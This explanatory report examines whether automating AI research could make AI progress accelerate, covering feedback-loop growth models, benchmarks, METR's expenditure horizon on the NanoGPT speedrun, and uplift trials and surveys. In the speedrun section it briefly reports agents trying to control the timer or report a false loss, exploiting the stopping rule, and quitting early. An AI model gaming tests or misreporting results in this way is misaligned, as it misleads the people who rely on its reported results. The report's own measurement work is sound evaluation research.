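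Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a related point: automating AI research will speed up progress even if no software intelligence explosion follows. Davidson's calculator estimates by how much, on the assumption that compute keeps growing at its present exponential rate. Part of the speed-up comes from faster growth in the research workforce. Today it grows as fast as companies can hire, whereas an automated workforce grows with the supply of compute. The rest comes from the feedback loop, and the Jones model shows how large that part is. Let research effort grow at a rate n for outside reasons, such as new chips, and let AI add m times the growth rate of A. In steady growth, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, so

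*g = (λ/β) × (n + m × g), which gives g = (λ/β) × n / (1 − G)*

Feedback therefore multiplies the steady growth rate by 1/(1 − G). The multiplier is 2 at a loop strength of 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. Using quick guesses for the inputs, Davidson finds that software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute for the other half, total progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

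In all these cases, the growth rate rises to a new level and stays there, but it would fall again if compute stopped growing. A company's rate of progress could double as its loop strength went from 0 to 0.5. Even a large observed speed-up is therefore weak evidence for a loop strength above 1.

### Tasks that AI does not speed up

The slope depends heavily on the parts of research that AI doesn't help with. The basic arithmetic is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains from additional processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

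*1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Suppose AI does 40 per cent of the work in a research project. If it does this part ten times faster, the project runs 1.56 times faster. At a hundred times faster, the figure is 1.66, and if AI's part becomes instantaneous, it is 1.67. The higher the project's productivity, the less it gains from further increases in AI's speed. Before any speedup, making AI's part 1 per cent faster speeds up the project by 0.4 per cent. Once that part is ten times faster, the same increase yields only 0.06 per cent, and at a hundred times faster it yields 0.007 per cent.

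This limit applies only while p stays fixed. Better systems also take over new tasks, which raises p and the limit with it. If the automated work takes no time, raising p from 40 to 80 per cent lifts the speed-up from 1.67 to 5, and raising it from 90 to 95 per cent lifts the speed-up from 10 to 20. Eth and Davidson point out that when AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, the human researchers can all move to the remaining 5 per cent, which then get 20 times the human effort they get now. Amdahl's law therefore does not rule out acceleration, but it makes acceleration depend much more on how quickly AI takes over new tasks than on how fast it does the ones it already has. A laboratory that measured only how fast its coding agents write code would miss how quickly they are taking over new tasks.

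Some tasks may remain difficult to automate for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues mention research "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In that case, each additional AI system contributes less, because they all have to wait for the same few people.

### Experiments that need compute

How far the need for experimental compute limits the loop depends on how easily labour can replace it. Write N for the combined labour of people and AI systems, E for experimental compute, and set both to 1 at the start. One possible formula for research effort is

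*R = N^0.5 × E^0.5*

Here, ten times more labour on the same chips gives 3.2 times the research effort, and a hundred times more gives 10 times. A 1 per cent increase in labour always adds 0.5 per cent. Another formula makes the two inputs strong complements, which means that each is of little use without the other:

*R = 2 / (1/N + 1/E)*

Ten times more labour now gives 1.8 times the research effort, a hundred times more gives 1.98 times, and no amount gives more than twice. An additional 1 per cent of labour raises research effort by 0.5 per cent at the starting level, by 0.09 per cent after the tenfold increase, and by 0.01 per cent after the hundredfold increase. The formula is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of the tasks that AI cannot do.

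The two formulas agree at the start, so a laboratory that had made only small changes to its staff could not tell them apart. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the degree of substitution from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If doubling the researchers would add little and doubling both would add a lot, the inputs are strong complements.

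Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by pointing out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each experiment needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many, so E grows along with A without any new hardware. This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed kind, but it fails if they have to test each idea on models close to the current best, because the saved compute then goes into bigger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with the compute used in training.

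Time is a separate constraint, since training a new generation of models can take months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay before an improvement returns as greater research capability. Its model also has a "recursive gain" from AI capability to later research productivity and a "frontier hardness" that plays much the same role as β. Adding a fixed delay to the Jones model would leave the threshold at 1. But research effort would then depend on the systems of some months earlier, so it could not become infinite in finite time, although progress could still accelerate enormously.

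### Gains in only one part of the algorithm

AI may speed up work on some kinds of algorithm and leave others as they were. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting algorithmic efficiency into two parts, A1 and A2, of which AI helps to improve only A2. If training a model requires two processes and their compute costs add up, then

*1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2*

Suppose each process uses half of the compute. Making the second one ten times more efficient cuts total compute use to 55 per cent of its original level, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. The feedback loop may be strong at first, when improvements to the second process still raise overall efficiency substantially, but it weakens as the unimproved process accounts for nearly all of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt".

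A spurt can also end because an algorithm can't be improved any further. For example, if a laboratory's kernels (small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip) run at 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, they can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as when speeding up a program that must give the same output as before. New model architectures are harder to check. An early surge in easily checked work would therefore be a poor guide to how long the acceleration would last.

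Some algorithms pay off only in large training runs, which creates another weak point. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that past algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, and illustrate an extreme case with the formula

*C = min(A, T) × T*

where T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too, so the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is zero and the loop is broken. This would be bad news for a software-only explosion. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they had ever larger runs to work with. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs. The historical pattern does not show whether they would find any.

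### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs AI systems that are good at AI research, and these need not be good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replace the single capability C with a narrow capability C1, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad capability C2, which determines how useful AI is to the rest of the economy. Only C1 appears in the loop strength:

*G = (λ/β) × (d ln R / d ln C1) × (d ln C1 / d ln A)*

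Algorithmic efficiency can accelerate without general usefulness accelerating too. This could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but progress in other practical work depends on data that AI companies do not have.

For C2 to accelerate as well, the percentage gain it gets from each doubling of A must shrink more slowly than the time each doubling takes. At a loop strength of 1.2 and β equal to 1, each doubling of A takes 87 per cent as long as the last, so it must bring more than 87 per cent of the previous gain. Broad capability therefore accelerates if every doubling brings the same percentage gain, but its growth slows if each brings only 80 per cent of the previous gain, even though the algorithms behind it are improving faster and faster.

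If AI speeds up AI research before it speeds up other work, an index that averages over many kinds of task, or a statistic such as economic output, could change little at first. AI research productivity would rise immediately, because it depends on the capability that feeds back into AI progress. However, a sharp rise in research productivity would not by itself show that AI was about to transform medicine or manufacturing.

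Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the clean division is a strong simplification. The narrow group would probably include mathematics and most programming, where results are easy to check, and these matter to the economy. Narrow progress could also help with tasks of every kind. For example, an AI system that only searched for better benchmark results might find a method for learning from far fewer examples.

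### Loops through revenue and compute

Loop strength, as defined here, holds compute constant. But better AI systems earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models this case using several stocks that feed one another, such as algorithms, chips and data. The model has a grid in which each entry is the effect of one stock on the growth of another. Growth accelerates only if the grid's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that summarises the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1.

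Cunningham and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the loops' contributions add up. If the algorithmic loop contributes 0.7 and the economic loops 0.4, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates although no single loop could sustain the acceleration. A loop strength below 1 with compute held constant therefore rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, but not one in which AI revenue also funds more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about an 80 per cent chance that the chip-production loop alone would be enough for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and they leave them out when they put numbers into the model.

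## What benchmarks and time horizons show about AI research ability

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much research effort rises as AI systems become more capable. One way to look for this rise is to give a system a research task, leave it to work alone, and score the result. Converting that score into research effort requires knowing how much human work the same result would have taken, which many benchmarks don't include. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI system can rerun the code of a published paper and get the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, reports that AI systems managed this about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the top score fifteen months later. Researchers can probably now leave much of this checking to AI, but the score doesn't show how many hours that saves, or how much of their week researchers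 used to spend rerunning other people's code.

### Agents and people on equal budgets

RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025) come closer to measuring productivity, because they compare AI agents with people at equal amounts of time or money. RE-Bench consists of engineering problems from machine-learning research. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, RE-Bench's designers chose problems on which most human experts can make progress in a full eight hours. Scores are continuous, so a larger improvement earns more credit. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. For both benchmarks, researchers plotted how agents' and people's scores rise with time or spending.

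Agents score higher than people when the time budget is small, but lower when it is large. A plausible reason is that an agent can read the code and try the standard improvements within minutes, while a person needs hours to understand the problem but then keeps finding things to improve. Agents have become much better since these benchmarks came out, but METR still considered the pattern a good description of them in 2026. A benchmark that ended after an hour could therefore make an agent look like a replacement for a researcher, even if the researcher would be far ahead by the end of the week.

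RE-Bench's cost comparison also leaves out the compute used to run experiments, which is one of the scarce inputs to the feedback loop. An agent that saves a researcher a day by running ten times as many experiments may add nothing to a laboratory with no spare chips.

Developers often reduce these comparisons to whether an agent reaches a set score. METR notes that the system cards Anthropic and OpenAI published for their 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, report whether an agent reaches a score that takes the average person a certain number of hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos Preview passed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. This is a strong result, and beating people on a small time budget required nothing comparable. But passing at 40 hours doesn't show whether the agent would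 still match a person who had 80.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, and calls Claude's performance on this kind of work superhuman.

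The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, so it does not mean that real training runs could become 52 times faster. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) mentions a 142-fold speed-up on AlgoTune, another optimisation benchmark, where an agent replaced plain Python with calls to a standard numerical library. Code that a laboratory has already tuned for years offers few gains of this kind.

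Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative than the multiple itself, which is reasonable because all the models started from the same code. The comparison with people is weaker because it has only one data point, 4 times faster after four to eight hours, and Anthropic does not report how far the researcher would get in a week. The test also does not measure how much of research is work like this. By Amdahl's law, if a researcher spends 5 per cent of her time speeding up code, an agent that does it instantly raises her output by only about 5 per cent, not counting the compute the faster code saves.

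Choosing what to do next takes up more of a researcher's day. To test how well AI makes this choice, Anthropic searched records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the AI's or the researcher's step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

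These figures come from moments when the human choice was known to be poor. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If all of a researcher's decisions resembled one set or the other, a model that won 64 per cent of the time on the poor choices and 20 per cent on the strong ones would win more than half the time overall only when more than two thirds of the decisions were poor.

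Such a model could still be useful. A researcher can ignore its suggestions, so she gains whenever she recognises one that is better than her own idea. But the test did not measure whether researchers recognise better suggestions, and nobody carried out the proposed steps to see whether they worked. The test also did not measure how much time a better step would have saved, so avoiding a ten-minute detour counted the same as avoiding a wasted week. The researchers had already chosen the problem, and Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals.

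### The time horizon as a proxy

METR's time horizon is a natural proxy to consider for research productivity because it has a real unit, hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. Most of the tasks are in software. The shortest take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest include the eight-hour problems from RE-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and calculates the horizon from the results.

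These tasks are almost too easy to measure the best models. METR found that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and said that this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and long tasks are expensive to create because somebody has to do them first to find out how long they take. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tries to avoid this problem by converting Mythos Preview's rise on a capability index into 2.86 doublings of the horizon, from 12 hours for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, to 87 hours. But the 87-hour estimate is only the index score in different units, so it provides no evidence that the model can do two weeks' worth of work. The conversion also depends on the old relation between the two measures holding beyond the range in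 which anyone has checked it.

Even a precisely measured horizon would depend on METR's choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a typical test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But research involves many messy tasks, so a horizon based mostly on tidy ones could overstate how much research a system can take over.

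How much a longer horizon raises research productivity depends on how people use the system. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon completes it half the time. The researcher spends an hour explaining the task and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. On average she needs 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, so her uplift is 1.6. If explaining and checking takes four hours, the average is eight hours and the agent saves no time. If a better model with a longer horizon completes the task 75 per cent of the time, the average falls from 5 hours to 3 in the first case, a 67 per cent rise in productivity, and from 8 to 6 in the second, a 33 per cent rise. The feedback loop depends on the size of this productivity gain, which METR's tasks do not measure.

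METR names two further problems. The method scores each attempt as a success or a failure, which loses information on tasks that can be graded more finely. It also doesn't specify how much the agent may spend on running itself or on experiments. This mattered little when agents stopped long before they had cost as much as a person, but it matters for agents whose results keep improving as they spend more.

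### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, to deal with these two problems. An agent's expenditure horizon on an optimisation problem is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

Finding the expenditure horizon requires two curves. The agent's curve shows the best result it has reached at each level of spending, including the cost of running both the model and its experiments. The human curve shows what people achieve for the same money. METR approximates the human curve with a straight line because it only needs the cost of the next few improvements. If the agent makes quick gains and then slows down, its curve starts above the human line and later crosses it, and the expenditure horizon is the point where they cross.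 If the agent never fell behind, the curves would not cross and the horizon would be undefined. METR remarks that if this were true throughout frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must bring the model's loss down to 3.28 on a fixed sample of text that it has not trained on. They can change almost anything else, including the model's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and the code that runs on the chips. They set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest suits the method because progress has been fairly regular and takes little compute to check. It also has some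 bearing on real research, since developers of much larger models have adopted Muon, an optimizer that contestants invented for the speedrun.

To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. The six took about 142 hours and reduced the training time by 9.8 per cent in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and related discussion. Its estimates were lower than the contestants' own, so METR multiplied them by 1.58 and got about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

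The six records varied widely around the average. One took 5 hours and gained 1.3 per cent, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3 per cent. At these rates, a gain of 1 per cent took from about 4 hours to more than 50. Most of the time went on ideas that didn't work. One contestant also reported about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation over the year, which METR left out. Divided among his 18 records, this comes to 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews. METR also left out what the contestants spent on compute, because it came to only a few thousand dollars each across all their records.

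The cost of a 1 per cent gain barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones model, this means β is about zero, so progress did not get harder as the algorithm improved. METR finds this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

METR then started six AI models from record 78, which a contestant had set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each model worked alone for up to five days, could spend up to $10,000, and had 32 H100 chips for its experiments. METR's software prompted the models to continue because they often tried to stop after little effort.

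Most of the apparent progress came from noise. Training times vary slightly between runs, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will seem to improve even if none of its changes helps. METR reran each solution that claimed progress at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished, which gives both an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The highest was Claude Opus 4.8's, with a real gain of about 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and had a horizon of $2,300. At METR's estimate of human costs, people would have achieved Opus 4.8's whole gain for about $3,750, while its run cost around $10,000. All the human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 comes to about $250,000.

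The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas, though these accounted for only 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one". Most of the others adjusted settings, and he thought they would help little with other models. Some changes exploited the rule that a run ends when it reaches the target loss. For instance, GPT-5.5's code stopped updating a large part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saved time in the speedrun but would be too brittle for general use. METR had already redesigned the task after agents in earlier trials tried to control the timer or report a false loss.

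The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for each 1 per cent gain, but $120 if they needed $1,000. The contestant's 500 uncounted hours show how easily the estimate could be off by a factor of two. METR responds that a different human cost should not change the models' ranking much, and that the gain an agent achieves before people overtake it varies less than the dollar figure. The $3,300 is therefore best read as a rough sign that agents could do a small amount of frontier optimisation more cheaply than people.

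METR's set-up may have put the agents at a disadvantage. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR believes a more efficient set-up would lower the cost considerably, but does not expect it to raise the maximum gain by much. The starting record also included work by AI agents, which may have left fewer improvements for other agents to find. METR had started earlier trials from a record of November 2024, but found that Claude Opus 4.7 had memorized the improvements people had made since then and was applying them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose whether they train their models on the speedrun.

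The problem itself also limits what the experiment shows. The speedrun's model is far smaller than the ones laboratories release, and much of AI research has no single number to optimise. METR's method would struggle to estimate either curve where progress comes in rare breakthroughs. The experiment also covers only models up to Opus 4.8, and newer ones may do better. The Decoder, in *METR introduces a new metric*, notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic claims Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends.

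### Why a second run adds little

Even if an agent achieves more than a person for $1,000, a laboratory cannot get ten times the gain by running it ten times. Cunningham and Shetty explain why by comparing research to picking apples, where the apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. A person can reach all of them, slowly, while a robot picks quickly but can only reach the low ones. Once the robot has picked those, running it again finds almost nothing, however cheap it is.

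With h for the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

*apples left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)*

Here x_H and x_A are the money spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each group finds apples. Both kinds of spending reduce the first term, which stands for the low apples, but only spending on people reduces the second.

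Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples, of which a robot can reach 200. For each unit of money spent, the robot picks 90 per cent of the reachable apples that are left, and a person picks 10 per cent of all the apples that are left. The table shows how many they have picked in total as spending grows.

| Units of money spent | Robot only | Person only | Robot for one unit, then the person |
|---|---|---|---|
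| 1 | 180 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 198 | 190 | 262 |
| 3 | 200 | 271 | 336 |
| 4 | 200 | 344 | 402 |

The robot picks 180 apples with the first unit and 18 with the second. It is well ahead of the person after one unit and far behind after three. RE-Bench and PaperBench show the same pattern. The robot's expenditure horizon is about 2.1 units. The best plan is to use the robot first and then switch to the person.

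The model also predicts how earlier work affects an agent. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, the robot's first unit yields 90 apples instead of 180, but the person's yields 50 instead of 100, so the robot is still 1.8 times as productive. If another robot has already picked apples there, the person loses little, but the new robot finds almost nothing. A laboratory that tested its agents on old code no agent had worked on would therefore overestimate how much they could add to its current code.

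The robot's first unit of spending saves money only once. It picks 180 apples, which would have cost 1.9 units of human work, so it saves 0.9 units no matter how long the person continues afterwards. Stopping the robot slightly earlier, as soon as the person would pick faster, saves a little more. METR calls the saving at that point the "cost saving" and considers it closer to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon. After spending four units, the laboratory has made as much progress as a person alone would with 4.9 units, which is 1.22 times the spending. After 20 units, the ratio is only 1.04. The productivity gain from an agent that works alone thus looks large just after its release and then shrinks until a better agent appears.

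In the growth models described earlier, a more capable AI system permanently raises research effort. In the apple-picking model, each new system instead produces a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur into a smooth trend in practice, because companies release models often and human discoveries create new easy improvements for agents to find. Whether the feedback loop sustains itself then depends on how many improvements each more capable system can find that earlier systems could not. In terms of METR's time horizon, they write, growth becomes explosive if each doubling of the horizon improves agents' optimisation ability enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. The trend in time horizons is not enough to determine whether this condition holds, because that depends on which improvements remain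 undiscovered.

The evidence is fairly consistent that agents mostly find easy improvements. Muon, which people invented, cut the speedrun's training time by 21 per cent. Two of the improvements that AI systems contributed, a faster library call and a merger of two operations on the chip, cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. When the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his training code for two days, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

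Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how far the agents can get are much less certain. They equate the reach of the March 2026 agents with about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Their model also assumes that people and agents search at random, whereas a good researcher chooses where to look, and it ignores how scarce compute limits both people and agents.

### From passing tests to usable research

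An automatic test can accept work that a person would reject. In March 2026, METR published a study of patches, or proposed code changes, that recent AI agents had written for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but according to the summary in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them. At that rate, an agent that scored 80 per cent on the benchmark would produce a usable patch for about 40 per cent of the problems. METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an earlier check on a few real software tasks, in which the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

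The rejected patches may still be useful, because an agent might have fixed many of them after a few comments from the maintainer. People also revise their code after a review, and METR's conclusion applies to agents that get no human feedback or other help. But someone has to read the code and write the comments, and benchmark scores don't include that time. As the earlier example of the eight-hour task showed, whether an agent saves any work can depend on how long the checking takes.

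Open-ended research is harder to test automatically because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. An agent might complete all the programming and still produce nothing that experts would accept.

Anthropic nonetheless found a way to score one such project. It gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

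The budgets differed but were of the same order of magnitude. Two researchers working 40 hours each at METR's rate of $150 an hour would cost $12,000, excluding compute. It matters more that people at Anthropic had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. Anthropic also reports that the method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it releases. The experiment shows that agents can now do very well at research that has a reliable score. How much this raises productivity depends on how many research problems people can set up to be scored reliably, and how much work that takes.

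Even an accurate measure of what agents can do alone would miss much of their effect on research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that people at Anthropic attributed the speed-up of their research mainly to AI assistance and less to fully autonomous work. An agent that is useless without supervision would have an expenditure horizon of zero but could still greatly speed up the person who supervises it. Assistance can also slow people down if they spend more time on an agent's mistakes than it saves them. METR therefore suggests a third curve for people who work with an agent, which would lie above the other two if those people always knew when to use it. Estimating that curve would take an experiment that compares people with and without AI on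 the same problem.

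## Experiments and surveys on how much AI helps researchers

In the first half of 2025, METR compared how fast people worked with and without AI, although it studied software developers rather than AI researchers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that the developers worked more slowly with AI but believed they had worked faster.

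### METR's 2025 trial

The 16 developers in the trial regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they worked on each task, including changes they made after another developer's review.

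Choosing the tasks before the coin toss avoids a weakness of earlier field studies, which found that AI raised developers' output by 14 to 51 per cent. Those studies used measures such as lines of code or proposed changes, which can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write longer code or developers may split a job into smaller pieces. Laboratory studies also found large time savings, but on artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of code in the models' training data.

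Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economics experts had predicted a 39 per cent saving and machine learning experts 38 per cent. Uplift is output with AI divided by output without it. The developers' estimate after the trial implies an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84.

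The developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed. If they had known when it would help, allowing it should hardly have slowed them down, so the slowdown suggests they often used AI on tasks where it took more time than it saved. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against another six, while the rest remained unclear. Many of the likely causes were specific to the setting. The developers knew their own code very well, their projects averaged 1.1 million lines and had high standards for new contributions, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before.

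The 19 per cent figure is now out of date. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trial's other finding, that developers misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, is more relevant because most later figures rely on people's own estimates.

### Why the follow-up gave a weak signal

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers needed 18 per cent less time and the new recruits 4 per cent less, uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the recruits.

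METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because random assignment would have barred them from using AI on half of their tasks. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

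Leaving the tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial can hide most of its effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. Together they take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 hours with AI, an uplift of 2.9. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR measures 16 hours against 15.2, an uplift of 1.05.

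METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may be those who use AI most. It believes AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running and couldn't easily say how long either task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

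METR is considering several new designs. More people might follow the rules if trials were shorter and paid better. METR could also give everyone the same set of tasks, which would stop developers from holding any back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would also remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but people who rely on AI would be even less willing to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

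### What technical workers report

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, and they can reach many more people than experiments. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers, and published the results in May.

METR asked respondents one question about speed and three about value. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would take without AI. For the value questions, it told them to consider what they, their team or its leadership would find valuable. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third value question was what fraction of their work's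 value they would have produced without AI.

The medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2, and the median for speed was 3. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

METR gives several reasons for caution. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly the same answer but did not. Seven respondents claimed an uplift of at least 10 on two or more value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported lower uplift than any other group. METR tentatively thinks this is because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected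 for people's optimism, but they might also have overcorrected or had work that AI helps with less.

The respondents' recollection of a 1.3 uplift in March 2025 is another reason for doubt. Developers in METR's trial believed at the time that their uplift was close to that, while the measured uplift was 0.84. The survey respondents were different people with different jobs, so their memories may be accurate. But if people in 2026 overestimated uplift by the same factor as the developers in the trial, about 1.5, a reported uplift of 2 would mean an actual uplift of about 1.3.

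METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer came to 29 per cent of their salary. METR treats this as weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and most of the benefit of a more productive employee goes to the employer.

### Polls inside AI companies

Anthropic's technical staff gave a much higher figure in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, estimating on average that the model multiplied their productivity by about 4. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, reports the average as a geometric mean, which is less affected by a few very high answers than an ordinary mean.

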